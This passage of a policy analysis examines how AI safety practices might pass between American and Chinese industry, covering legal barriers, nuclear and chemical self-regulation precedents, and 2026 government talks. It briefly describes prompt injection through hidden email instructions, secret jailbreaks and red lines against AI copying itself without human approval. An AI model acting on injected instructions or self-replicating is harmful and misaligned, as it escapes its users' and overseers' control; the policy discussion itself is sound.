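Even companies from the same country must be careful about sharing information. American law forbids competitors to agree to fix prices or limit what they sell, and a court may treat the exchange of sensitive business information as evidence of such an agreement. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law, but they made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices. FDD argues that this makes AI companies cautious, because evidence of distillation may include large amounts of user data. FDD wants new legislation, so it has a reason to stress the obstacle. But Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law, even though the Forum says its legal arrangements already ensure compliance.

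Companies can usually agree on how to measure a dangerous capability without reducing competition. An agreement not to release models above some threshold would be legally riskier, because the companies would be jointly keeping a product off the market. They could argue that the public benefits from the delay, but they would have to do so in court. A 2004 American law reduces the legal risk for standards organisations but not for the companies that take part, so it would help the planned standards authority more than its members.

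Excluding competitors carries a risk too. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models, though Meta and many of these developers aren't expected to be in the first round of evaluations. Chinese developers would have a similar complaint if the authority shut them out and a standard became a condition of doing business. China's competition law forbids industry associations from organising anticompetitive agreements among their members.

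### Export controls and the exemption for standards

US export controls cover technical information as well as goods, so an American engineer can break them by explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague at a meeting. The controls don't cover information that is already public. Huawei and Cambricon can therefore work on PyTorch, whose code is open to everyone, even though both companies are on the US Entity List and exports to them require a licence.

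After Huawei was added to the US Entity List in 2019, some American companies participated less in standards meetings that Huawei attended. The Commerce Department responded in 2020 with an exemption for standards work involving Huawei. It extended the exemption to other listed companies in 2022 and to more kinds of activity in 2024. The exemption covers only less sensitive technology and some encryption, and applies only when the participants intend to publish the resulting standard.

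This makes it much easier to work together on a published AI safety test than on a private warning. Engineers from both countries could discuss how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, as long as they aimed to produce a public standard and avoided sensitive technology. The exemption wouldn't cover a working jailbreak that several labs want to keep secret until they have fixed it. Whether sharing it would require a licence at all depends on what it contains, and Meserole wanted the government to clarify this, among other things.

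Zhipu had signed both the Seoul commitments and the Chinese ones before it went on the Entity List in January 2025. It has made more written safety promises than any other Chinese company, but it is also among those that American companies have the most legal trouble talking to.

### Company bans and the 48-hour rule

Some barriers are company policy. OpenAI began blocking access to its developer tools from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned by companies in China or other unsupported countries, wherever they operate. It cited the risks of distillation and of Chinese authorities making such companies hand over data. The ban covers a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary even if its intended use of Claude is harmless. Anthropic could make exceptions for joint safety testing, since it wrote the rule, but a Chinese lab can't simply buy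 access to Claude to check Anthropic's safety claims itself.

A Chinese rule makes the reverse exchange difficult. Since September 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment in China must report security flaws in their products to an MIIT platform within 48 hours of learning about them. The rule also bans sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's supplier. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that reports to the ministry also reach bodies connected to China's main intelligence agency. Chinese intelligence could therefore learn about a flaw before most users have a fix.

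In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool inside a huge number of programs, and followed normal security practice by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. MIIT then suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't told the ministry in time. It isn't obvious that the 48-hour reporting duty applied, since Apache supplied the software, not Alibaba, but other Chinese companies will have noticed the penalty.

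A Forum with both American and Chinese members would run into this rule almost immediately. If an American member's model found a flaw in a Chinese member's product and warned it, the Chinese company would have to tell the ministry within two days. If the Chinese company found a flaw in somebody else's software, it couldn't lawfully post the details in the shared channel until they were public. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a network product, but lawyers on both sides would probably advise members to assume that it might.

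### Do the bodies that span both countries do the least?

| Body | Chinese participation | Closest work to frontier risk | What binds members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None | Dangerous-capability tests, thresholds, private warnings | Entry criteria; sharing is voluntary |
| PyTorch Foundation | Alibaba Cloud, Cambricon, Ant Group, Huawei | Secure file format and isolation for agents | Fees and procedures |
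| C2PA | TikTok | None; it tracks where content came from | Specification, for products that claim to conform |
| MLCommons | Alibaba, Baidu and Inspur at its founding | Chatbot safety test with a weapons category | Nothing on safety |
| Partnership on AI | Baidu, 2018 to 2020 | Voluntary guidance on releasing large models | Nothing on safety |
| World Digital Technology Academy | Ant Group, Baidu and Tencent specialists | Methods for attacking language models | Nothing; the standards are voluntary |
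| Seoul commitments | Zhipu, later MiniMax and 01.AI | Thresholds and a promise to stop | A public promise |
| AI Industry Alliance | Chinese companies | Red-teaming and safety teams | A public promise, with CAICT watching |

Industry bodies with Chinese members generally do less work on frontier risk. The Forum has the most detailed programme on frontier risk and no Chinese members, while the PyTorch Foundation has several Chinese members and does very little work on frontier risk. The Seoul commitments are the main exception, since they span both countries and contain the strongest promise in the table. But they came from governments, and no association helps signatories keep them. MLCommons is a partial exception because its test includes weapons.

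This doesn't show that Chinese members hold a body back. The PyTorch Foundation would do no more on weapons risk if every member were American, because its job is to maintain software, and the Partnership on AI didn't become a strict safety body after Baidu left. A better explanation is that companies from both countries join when their products have to work together, and most of that work can be public. The most useful work on frontier risk often involves secrets, such as an unfixed weakness in a model, which competition law, export controls and the 48-hour rule make hardest to share. A body with members from both countries could therefore go further than MLCommons has, for example by testing dangerous capabilities, if its members didn't have to exchange such secrets.

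The table also shows that hardly any of these bodies, with or without Chinese members, can make a member act on safety. C2PA's specification works because a record that doesn't follow it won't verify, so the failure is visible at once. By contrast, a developer can skip a test for dangerous capabilities and its product will work just as well.

The planned standards authority might change this even for companies that never join it. American cloud providers offer Chinese open-weight models to their customers, and Google, one of the authority's founders, has a cloud business. If the authority's tests covered every sufficiently capable model that its members host, a distributor could require a Chinese developer's model to go through an American safety test. But the founders haven't decided the authority's scope, and if the first round of evaluations leaves out open models, it will leave out most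 of the leading Chinese ones.

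## Industry safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

Hardly any AI industry body can make a member act on safety, but some older industries have gone further. Nuclear operators from rival countries have inspected one another's power stations since the early 1990s. Chemical manufacturers wrote a safety code that multinationals took to China, where it became an official standard. The nuclear reviews are the better precedent for cooperation between rivals, but there is much better evidence about what the chemical code achieved.

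### How nuclear operators review one another

In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. The accident hurt operators everywhere, because it gave people living near other reactors reason to worry. Soviet and Western operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run over 460 reactors. According to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*, it modelled many of its programmes on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

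WANO's main tool is the peer review. It started with a voluntary pilot in 1991, and hosting reviews later became an obligation of membership, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, WANO moved from reviewing each plant every six years to every four. The process now works roughly like this:

1. Each reactor unit sends WANO about 60 performance indicators every quarter. Most are early signs of trouble, such as a growing backlog of maintenance.
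2. A team from other operators visits the plant and compares how it runs with WANO's standards of excellence.
3. The team writes a report on the plant's strengths and on what it should improve.
4. WANO gives the member's chief executive a number that ranks the plant against the rest of the industry.
5. WANO follows up two years later. Between visits, it uses the quarterly data to decide how closely to work with the plant.

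WANO also reviews new reactors before they start up, and it examines how decisions at a company's headquarters affect safety at its plants.

Outsiders see almost none of this. WANO keeps its review results in a database for members only. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, runs similar reviews and shares cleared results with people in the industry on request. Engineers would be tempted to hide problems if they expected a report to reach the newspapers. But WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that companies preparing their first reactor may not be members yet, and so can't read the results that would help them most.

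WANO can't close a plant, so it relies on other kinds of pressure. A WANO leader interviewed by EPRI Journal (2017) hoped that chief executives would discuss their scores with one another, which would embarrass those with low ones. Operators also know that another Chernobyl would threaten their own plants. And every operator has a national regulator that can shut it down. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the American regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. WANO has no international regulator to turn to, because the IAEA's safety standards are mostly not binding until a government writes them into law.

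Chinese operators take part on the same terms as other members: they have to host reviews, and WANO collects quarterly data from their reactors. WANO opened a Hong Kong branch of its London office after Fukushima, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Building on the past*. By 2025 it was also setting up a regional centre in Shanghai, to join those in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. The reviews let foreign engineers walk around a Chinese power station and criticise its management in writing. No industry body arranges anything similar for Chinese and American AI labs.

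WANO has also survived a war between countries whose operators belong to it. Russian forces occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant in 2022. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* quotes Tom Mitchell, WANO's chairman at the time, as saying afterwards that the industry had "remained united". He was not a neutral judge, but WANO still had its Moscow centre when he stepped down.

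### Did the reviews make reactors safer?

WANO has completed more than 1,000 peer reviews, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. This is good evidence that operators adopted the practice. It is much harder to tell whether the reviews prevented accidents, partly because the results are secret and serious accidents are rare.

The closest public figure comes from an IAEA analysis of its own reviews, which found that operators had resolved or were making satisfactory progress on over 95% of findings by the follow-up visit about 18 months later. This shows that operators act on criticism from outsiders. But the IAEA was assessing its own programme, and an operator can resolve every finding even if the review missed the most dangerous problem.

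King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. American regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the reduction can't be attributed to INPO alone.

The Fukushima accident shows the limits of peer review. It happened after two decades of WANO reviews, in a country whose operators were members. A tsunami caused it, and a team that studies how staff run a plant won't necessarily notice that the sea wall is too low. An AI review that examined a developer's procedures could miss a dangerous model for much the same reason.

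### Responsible Care in the United States

American chemical manufacturers also acted after a disaster. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada, and required all its members to join. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

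Responsible Care contained over 100 management practices, on subjects from pollution to emergency planning with neighbours. It specified which activities companies should carry out but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote.

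King and Lenox tested whether companies in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme, cut their emissions faster than non-members. They studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions reports that American law requires. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what a plant of its size and type would normally emit. Companies with dirtier plants for their sector were more likely to join. In the basic comparison, members then improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so the safest reading is that the study found no benefit from membership.

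The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 members improved no faster than before, while non-members did improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing attention to them.

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If companies that struggled to cut pollution were more eager to join, members would look bad even if the code helped them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant under study.

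Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Suppose local pressure makes Dow Chemical clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work, so it joins. Its Louisiana plant then also counts as a member's plant, although nothing there has changed. Comparing many such plants with similar plants owned by non-members gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership. The estimate would be biased if Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, but that bias would make the code look more effective than it was, so it can't explain the result.

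Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with equivalent plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of progress. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain, because the working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no effect in most tests and an increase of 7 to 9% in a few. In its unadjusted figures, members' pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for non-members. The harm appears only after adjusting for differences between plants and companies, but none of the adjusted estimates suggests that the code reduced pollution on average.

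The best evidence for the programme comes from accident data. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Membership reduced these by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66.

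A company has its own reasons to prevent accidents, which destroy its equipment and injure its staff, but the benefits of cleaner air go mostly to its neighbours. This may explain why the same code seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. If so, an AI association without sanctions would have more success with practices that protect the developer, such as securing its models against theft, than with practices that mainly protect the public.

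The association made third-party certification mandatory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared 1,136 plants owned by members and non-members before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. It's also possible that certification mostly confirms that a management system exists. Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, and members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025). The council is the same association under a new name, and it still has an interest in reporting good results. Its pollution figure includes no comparison with non-members.

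The code seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. This gives companies a good reason to create a programme, but less reason to make it strict.

### Responsible Care in China

Multinational producers took the code to China through their association, the Association of International Chemical Manufacturers (AICM). Its chairman said AICM had been introducing Responsible Care there since its founding in 1988 (China Chemical Reporter, *AICM's Responsible Care Concept*, 2010). The Chinese industry's association also began promoting the code in 2002.

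By 2009, 53 companies and industrial parks had promised to follow Responsible Care, and 12 companies had published the first reports, according to China Chemical Reporter's *Twelve Chinese Enterprises Release Responsible Care Reports* (2009). Most companies evaluated themselves, with no agreed index or third-party review. Zhou Zhuye, the Chinese association's vice chairman, admitted that some companies didn't even meet their legal obligations.

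BASF's *Promoting Responsible Care in China* gives the German company a larger role. According to the document, Vice Premier Zhang Dejiang heard about the code at BASF's headquarters in 2008, went home and got the Chinese association to launch it. But the association had already been promoting the code for six years, so the visit more plausibly gave an existing campaign some high-level support.

In 2011 Responsible Care became a recommended standard for the Chinese chemical industry, and a revised version, *HG/T 4184-2023*, is now in force. This is the clearest example in the record of foreign business groups helping to get a safety practice adopted in China. Multinationals were asking Chinese companies to do more, and they had commercial reasons to ask. They already bore the cost of following the code elsewhere, and an explosion at a careless competitor would have damaged the reputation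 of every chemical plant in the country.

Chinese companies have shown their commitment mostly by signing documents. On 18 September 2015, about five weeks after explosions at the port of Tianjin, more than 300 Chinese chief executives signed the Responsible Care Global Charter in Shanghai, according to *All Aboard*, from the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA). BASF puts the number of companies at over 400.

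Six years later AICM's chairman, Jeff Zhu, told CHEManager that implementing the code "remains a major challenge" in a country with about 300,000 chemical companies. The main difficulty was still persuading local companies to take part. AICM had nearly 70 members at the time, and nearly 30 of them signed the charter in 2024 (Zhong, 2024, *Chemical makers commit to sustainable development, corporate responsibility*).

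Nobody seems to have measured the code's effect on Chinese plants as economists have in the United States. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because it relied on emissions reports that American companies must file. Research on other Chinese programmes is only loosely relevant. Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2015), in *Does commitment to environmental self-regulation matter?*, found that companies with stronger environmental commitments tended to use political connections to get green subsidies, and then improved their performance. Environmental commitments may therefore lead to results in China when the government subsidises them.

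Companies can also spread practices without an association. *Greening China* (Zeng and Eastin 2011) found that investors from countries with strict environmental rules applied their standards in their Chinese subsidiaries, and that provinces exporting to such countries tended to have better environmental records. This may have improved practices at Chinese factories more than the code did. It would have less effect on frontier AI while OpenAI and Anthropic stay out of the Chinese market.

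### The conditions in 2026

The nuclear and chemical programmes worked under different conditions, and frontier AI meets few of those that seem to have helped.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | American chemical companies | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared accident that hurt every member | Chernobyl | Bhopal | None on that scale |
| Few operators | About 125 members run most of the world's reactors | About 1,500 companies, of which 160 had joined by 1996 | Few leading developers, but anyone can alter published models |
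| Little rivalry over the technology | Mostly true of operators | No | No, between companies or governments |
| Outside inspection | Teams from other members | None at first, mandatory from 2005 | Some outside testing, but no inspections between American and Chinese labs |
| Sanctions | National regulators can close plants | No expulsions in the first decade | None at the Frontier Model Forum |

These conditions occurred together, so we can't tell from two industries which one matters most. Both programmes began after a terrible accident, but Responsible Care still didn't reduce pollution. In an article for the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King puts more weight on impartial checks and on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation. Li and colleagues' result suggests that checks alone may not be enough.

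AI regulators could supply some of that pressure, but the CAC doesn't require tests for dangerous capabilities, so it wouldn't penalise a Chinese lab for skipping them.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

WANO shows that rivals can cooperate on the safety of a strategic technology. Its founders met in Moscow while the Soviet Union and the United States still had missiles aimed at each other's cities. They didn't wait for a treaty or political agreement, and their governments kept control of the weapons. A few operators volunteered to host reviews in 1991, and reviews became mandatory once enough operators had found them tolerable. There are fewer leading AI developers than nuclear operators, so organising them should be easier in that respect.

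The nuclear operators also found a way to tell each other about weaknesses without publishing them, which is what AI companies find hardest. WANO says it has been working with INPO, the IAEA and a Japanese body on which of their reviews it could accept as equivalent to its own. That is close to the mutual recognition that would save AI developers money on testing.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on commercial secrets. A power station in Guangdong doesn't take customers from one in Georgia, and an American engineer who visits it learns little that would help a competitor. King and Lenox point out that regulation also reduced competition between nuclear companies in the United States. Much of an AI lab's commercial value lies in its methods. Reviewers from a rival lab would want to see how it trains and tests its models, which is the kind of knowledge that American companies accuse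 Chinese ones of stealing through distillation. The labs' governments would object too, since they treat the models as military and economic assets.

Nuclear reviewers had a shared idea of what a well-run plant looked like, developed over decades of operating similar reactors. AI developers still disagree about which tests show that a model is dangerous. A team from another lab could check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but there is not yet an agreed standard of excellence to rank the company against.

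The timing was also unusually good. By 1989 the Soviet government was easing its hostility towards the West, and Chernobyl had made secrecy look dangerous even in Moscow. Chinese and American leaders have at least put AI safety on their agenda, but they haven't had an accident that would make it embarrassing to refuse an inspection. Without one, Responsible Care in China is the likelier precedent. Hundreds of companies signed it and regulators have a standard to cite, but outsiders can't tell whether the plants are safer.

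## Which AI safety practices could travel through industry

Safety ideas from abroad have reached Chinese AI policy without anything like WANO or Responsible Care. Chinese journalists and scholars found some of them in foreign research, and scientists brought others home from meetings. The American and Chinese governments have also been discussing AI risks directly since May 2026. Foreign associations have played almost no visible part in any of this. Their potential contribution depends on the practice. A common version of some practices would save companies money, while others would require companies to reveal secrets.

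### Where the first AI rules came from

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) traces the provisions of China's rules on algorithms and deep synthesis back to the people behind them. The original motive was the party's wish to control what people see online. In 2016 the founder of ByteDance told a magazine that the company's news app, Toutiao, didn't need an editor-in-chief. The party's main newspaper attacked this view, and in 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

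Labelling grew out of public alarm about face-swapping. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a television clip, and the video went viral. That August a face-swapping app called Zao reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies required conspicuous labels on false audio and video made with deep learning. The 2022 deep synthesis rule went further, requiring a digital watermark in all generated or edited content and a visible label wherever the content might mislead people.

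Chinese writers borrowed freely from abroad during these years, and no American had to lobby for it. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research, and the sociologists who studied delivery workers drew on American academics. Sheehan mostly credits officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at Chinese platform companies with shaping the rules, and doesn't list foreign chambers of commerce.

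The Chinese state created the AI Industry Alliance, an industry association. In early 2019 the CAC asked the alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee ran workshops with universities and platform companies, drafted a pledge, and collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes. By 2020 the alliance was certifying news recommendation systems as "trustworthy". Certification did not fully protect companies legally, but it gave them a hint of where regulation was heading and helped them sell to government buyers. So an association can help a practice spread in China, at least when a regulator has asked it to.

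Tencent, which campaigned for the term "deep synthesis", also warned governments in its 2020 report against rushing to regulate. The CAC adopted both the term and the report's broad definition, which covers AI-written text and image enhancement as well as face swaps. Regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway, but Sheehan thinks the report may have contributed to a broader, though milder, one. If so, Tencent helped put watermarks on far more content even though it wanted lighter regulation.

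### The scientists' route

Concern about catastrophic risks took a different path. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it from a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s to the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Despite its English name, it isn't an industry association, and its Chinese name describes a research network. It brings together Tsinghua University, government-backed laboratories and think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT).

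The scientists had been meeting foreign colleagues for some time. In May 2023, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, some of them signed an open letter with Western scientists in Oxford. The computer scientist Andrew Yao helps convene a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The statement from the March 2024 meeting in Beijing proposed "red lines" for AI, such as copying itself without human approval or substantially helping someone design weapons of mass destruction.

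China attended the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. Some Chinese experts then wanted China to have one too. In July 2024 the party leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's institute. A network let the government include existing institutions without choosing one over the others.

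As of mid-2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It didn't test models, though several of its members did. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, so its support is weaker evidence of official concern than it looks. Still, no other frontier safety idea has moved so clearly from foreign meetings into a Chinese institution, and this one took only 15 months after Bletchley.

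The people involved had standing that a foreign chamber of commerce can't match, and none of them was asking officials for cheaper compliance. Xi had sent Yao a public letter of praise. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Fu Ying, who is closely connected to the association, is a former vice foreign minister and spoke for the legislature during the 2015 dispute over the Counterterrorism Law.

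Industry is barely present in the network. The member closest to industry is a research centre under MIIT that coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that this centre may be there to represent industrial development and balance the members most concerned with safety.

### The government talks of 2026

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted (Singer 2026, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*).

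During the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He added that the protocol would contain "U.S. best practices, U.S. values", which America would then spread to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. That framing is awkward for officials in Beijing, who would have to defend adopting the practices.

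According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents, leaving out chip export controls. After Xi's state visit later that week, both governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. They match closely, but the White House used "super intelligence", the president's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by" November, while Beijing promised it "in" November.

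Progress since then has been slow. A week after the announcement, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the channel as something Washington would propose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the governments would also exchange practices for testing models before release, but he gave no start date for the channel and didn't explain how alerts would work. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the main AI result Bessent reported was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By early December there was no clear public sign that the November round of the dialogue had taken place.

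Individual companies have a larger role in these talks than associations do. Bessent said in May that the US government was consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Singer wants developers closely involved because they can tell officials which details would give away intellectual property.

Associations have an interest in the agenda of the safety talks, since AmCham China wants narrower export controls and Beijing wanted the controls discussed in 2024. Singer argues that Washington should reject any trade of "chips for safety". An association that promoted such a trade would give sceptics in Washington a reason to distrust the talks altogether.

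### Six practices

Labelling of AI-generated content has the best chance of travelling through industry. China's 2025 measures impose duties on platforms as well as developers. Platforms must check posted files for a hidden label, and mark a post as suspected AI content if they find no label but detect signs of AI. The United States has no equivalent federal rule, but a California law due to take effect in August 2026 requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate. A common format would save money for companies that run platforms or sell generators in both countries, and they could label content while disclosing almost nothing about how their models work. C2PA, an industry coalition that TikTok helps to steer, already has a technical standard that can carry such labels.

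China's hidden labels also identify the service provider and give each item a reference number, which could help the authorities trace a post they dislike. A common format would be safer if it required only a mark that a file came from AI.

Security testing of AI applications checks whether an outsider can make a product misbehave, for example by hiding instructions in an email that an AI agent will read. Testers in the US and China adapted it from network penetration testing. Business customers want this testing. The US Treasury has been working with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities, and Chinese banks showed in 2015 that they will resist technology they don't trust. A developer that could show one test report to banks in both countries would save money, and it could fix any flaws before publishing the report. The World Digital Technology Academy's standards already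 include a testing method that specialists from both countries worked on.

Both countries also borrowed incident reporting from cybersecurity, but their rules have diverged. California's SB 53, the main American law on frontier AI, has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, usually within 15 days. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report fairly serious ones within four hours. No shared body collects reports of AI incidents. The closest is probably FIRST, an international association of computer security response teams with American and Chinese members. It suspended Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls.

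Disclosure of model vulnerabilities would be hard to carry through an association because China's 48-hour rule limits whom a Chinese lab may warn. Software companies in both countries accept the basic practice, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and publishes after a fix, and ISO and IEC have a standard for it. Suppliers would gain from warnings wherever they came from. A Chinese lab could still tell an American developer directly about a flaw in the developer's own model, if the lab's lawyers weren't too worried by Alibaba Cloud's punishment. But it couldn't warn a group of developers at once, which is the service an association would provide.

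Tests for dangerous capabilities exist in both the United States and China, though they are mostly voluntary. American developers and the government institutes developed the practice in the West. Chinese laboratories learned about it from published work and their scientists' contacts with foreign colleagues. Developers would gain from a common test only if both markets required one.

Risk frameworks with thresholds that halt development or release are the hardest practice to spread through industry. American labs published the first ones in 2023. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they choose the thresholds. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The pledge from China's AI Industry Alliance does not include thresholds.

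A developer that stops development alone loses customers to one that doesn't, and an association that organised a joint halt would run into competition law. The US government doesn't want such a commitment either. Its dialogue with China includes no promise to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. Chinese developers can copy a framework from the internet, but no industry body can oblige them to stop development.

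| Practice | In both countries? | Where each side got it | Would companies gain from a common version? | Secrets revealed | Shared body | Do regulators want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated content | Yes | China: face-swapping scandals, plus American research. US: media and software companies, then states | Yes, especially platforms | Very few | C2PA | China and some US states |
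| Security testing of applications | Yes | Both: network security | Yes, one report for many customers | Few, once flaws are fixed | World Digital Technology Academy; ISO and IEC | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Yes, with different triggers and deadlines | Both: cybersecurity | A little, from a common form | Failures and weak points | None for AI; governments plan a channel | Yes |
| Disclosure of model vulnerabilities | Yes, with conflicting rules | Both: software security | Yes, in principle | Nearly everything, until a fix | A published standard but no private channel | Yes, but China wants to be told first |
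| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Yes, mostly voluntary | US: the labs. China: scientists' contacts and Western publications | Only if both markets require tests | Depends what they share | None that links frontier developers | Both want to discuss methods |
| Frameworks with thresholds | Partly | US: the labs. China: the Seoul commitments and Shanghai researchers | No | Few in the text, many if outsiders check it | The Seoul commitments, which nobody enforces | Not if it means halting |

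### Two contested entries: capability tests and incident reports

Whether tests for dangerous capabilities can spread through industry depends partly on what "sharing a test" means, since the phrase has several possible meanings. Singer wants the two governments to start with testing. He reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark found the results of Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks similar to Anthropic's. The two sides may therefore already measure roughly the same dangers, and no industry body had to arrange it. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for Asia Society, thought Chinese authorities might be more receptive to proposals to stop criminals from misusing AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks than to proposals about loss of control.

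Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams. They would withhold how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data, and any specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. That seems right, but a test's outcome depends heavily on those details. A model can look harmless because the testers were bad at drawing out what it knows. If an American lab and a Chinese lab followed the same published method and got different results, neither could tell whether the other had tried hard enough.

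A third party could hold the secret test questions, as MLCommons does for chatbots. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Asia Society, without prompting, that they would support an international evaluation standard modeled on the IAEA, but such a body would answer to governments. Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skills to run the tests, but it develops models itself and doesn't appear to have the legal power to demand access to competitors' unreleased models. Foreign testers may have even more trouble getting access. In July, Chinese authorities were reportedly considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after discussing limits on overseas access with major technology companies.

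Industry could still agree on what a test report should contain. A useful report would include how long the testers tried, whether they first removed the model's refusals, which tools the model had, and how people without the model did on the same task. None of that information would help anyone build a weapon. Engineers could develop the reporting standard in public, which also fits the American exemption for standards work. Companies would need an incentive to take part, which they would have once regulators in both countries began asking for test reports.

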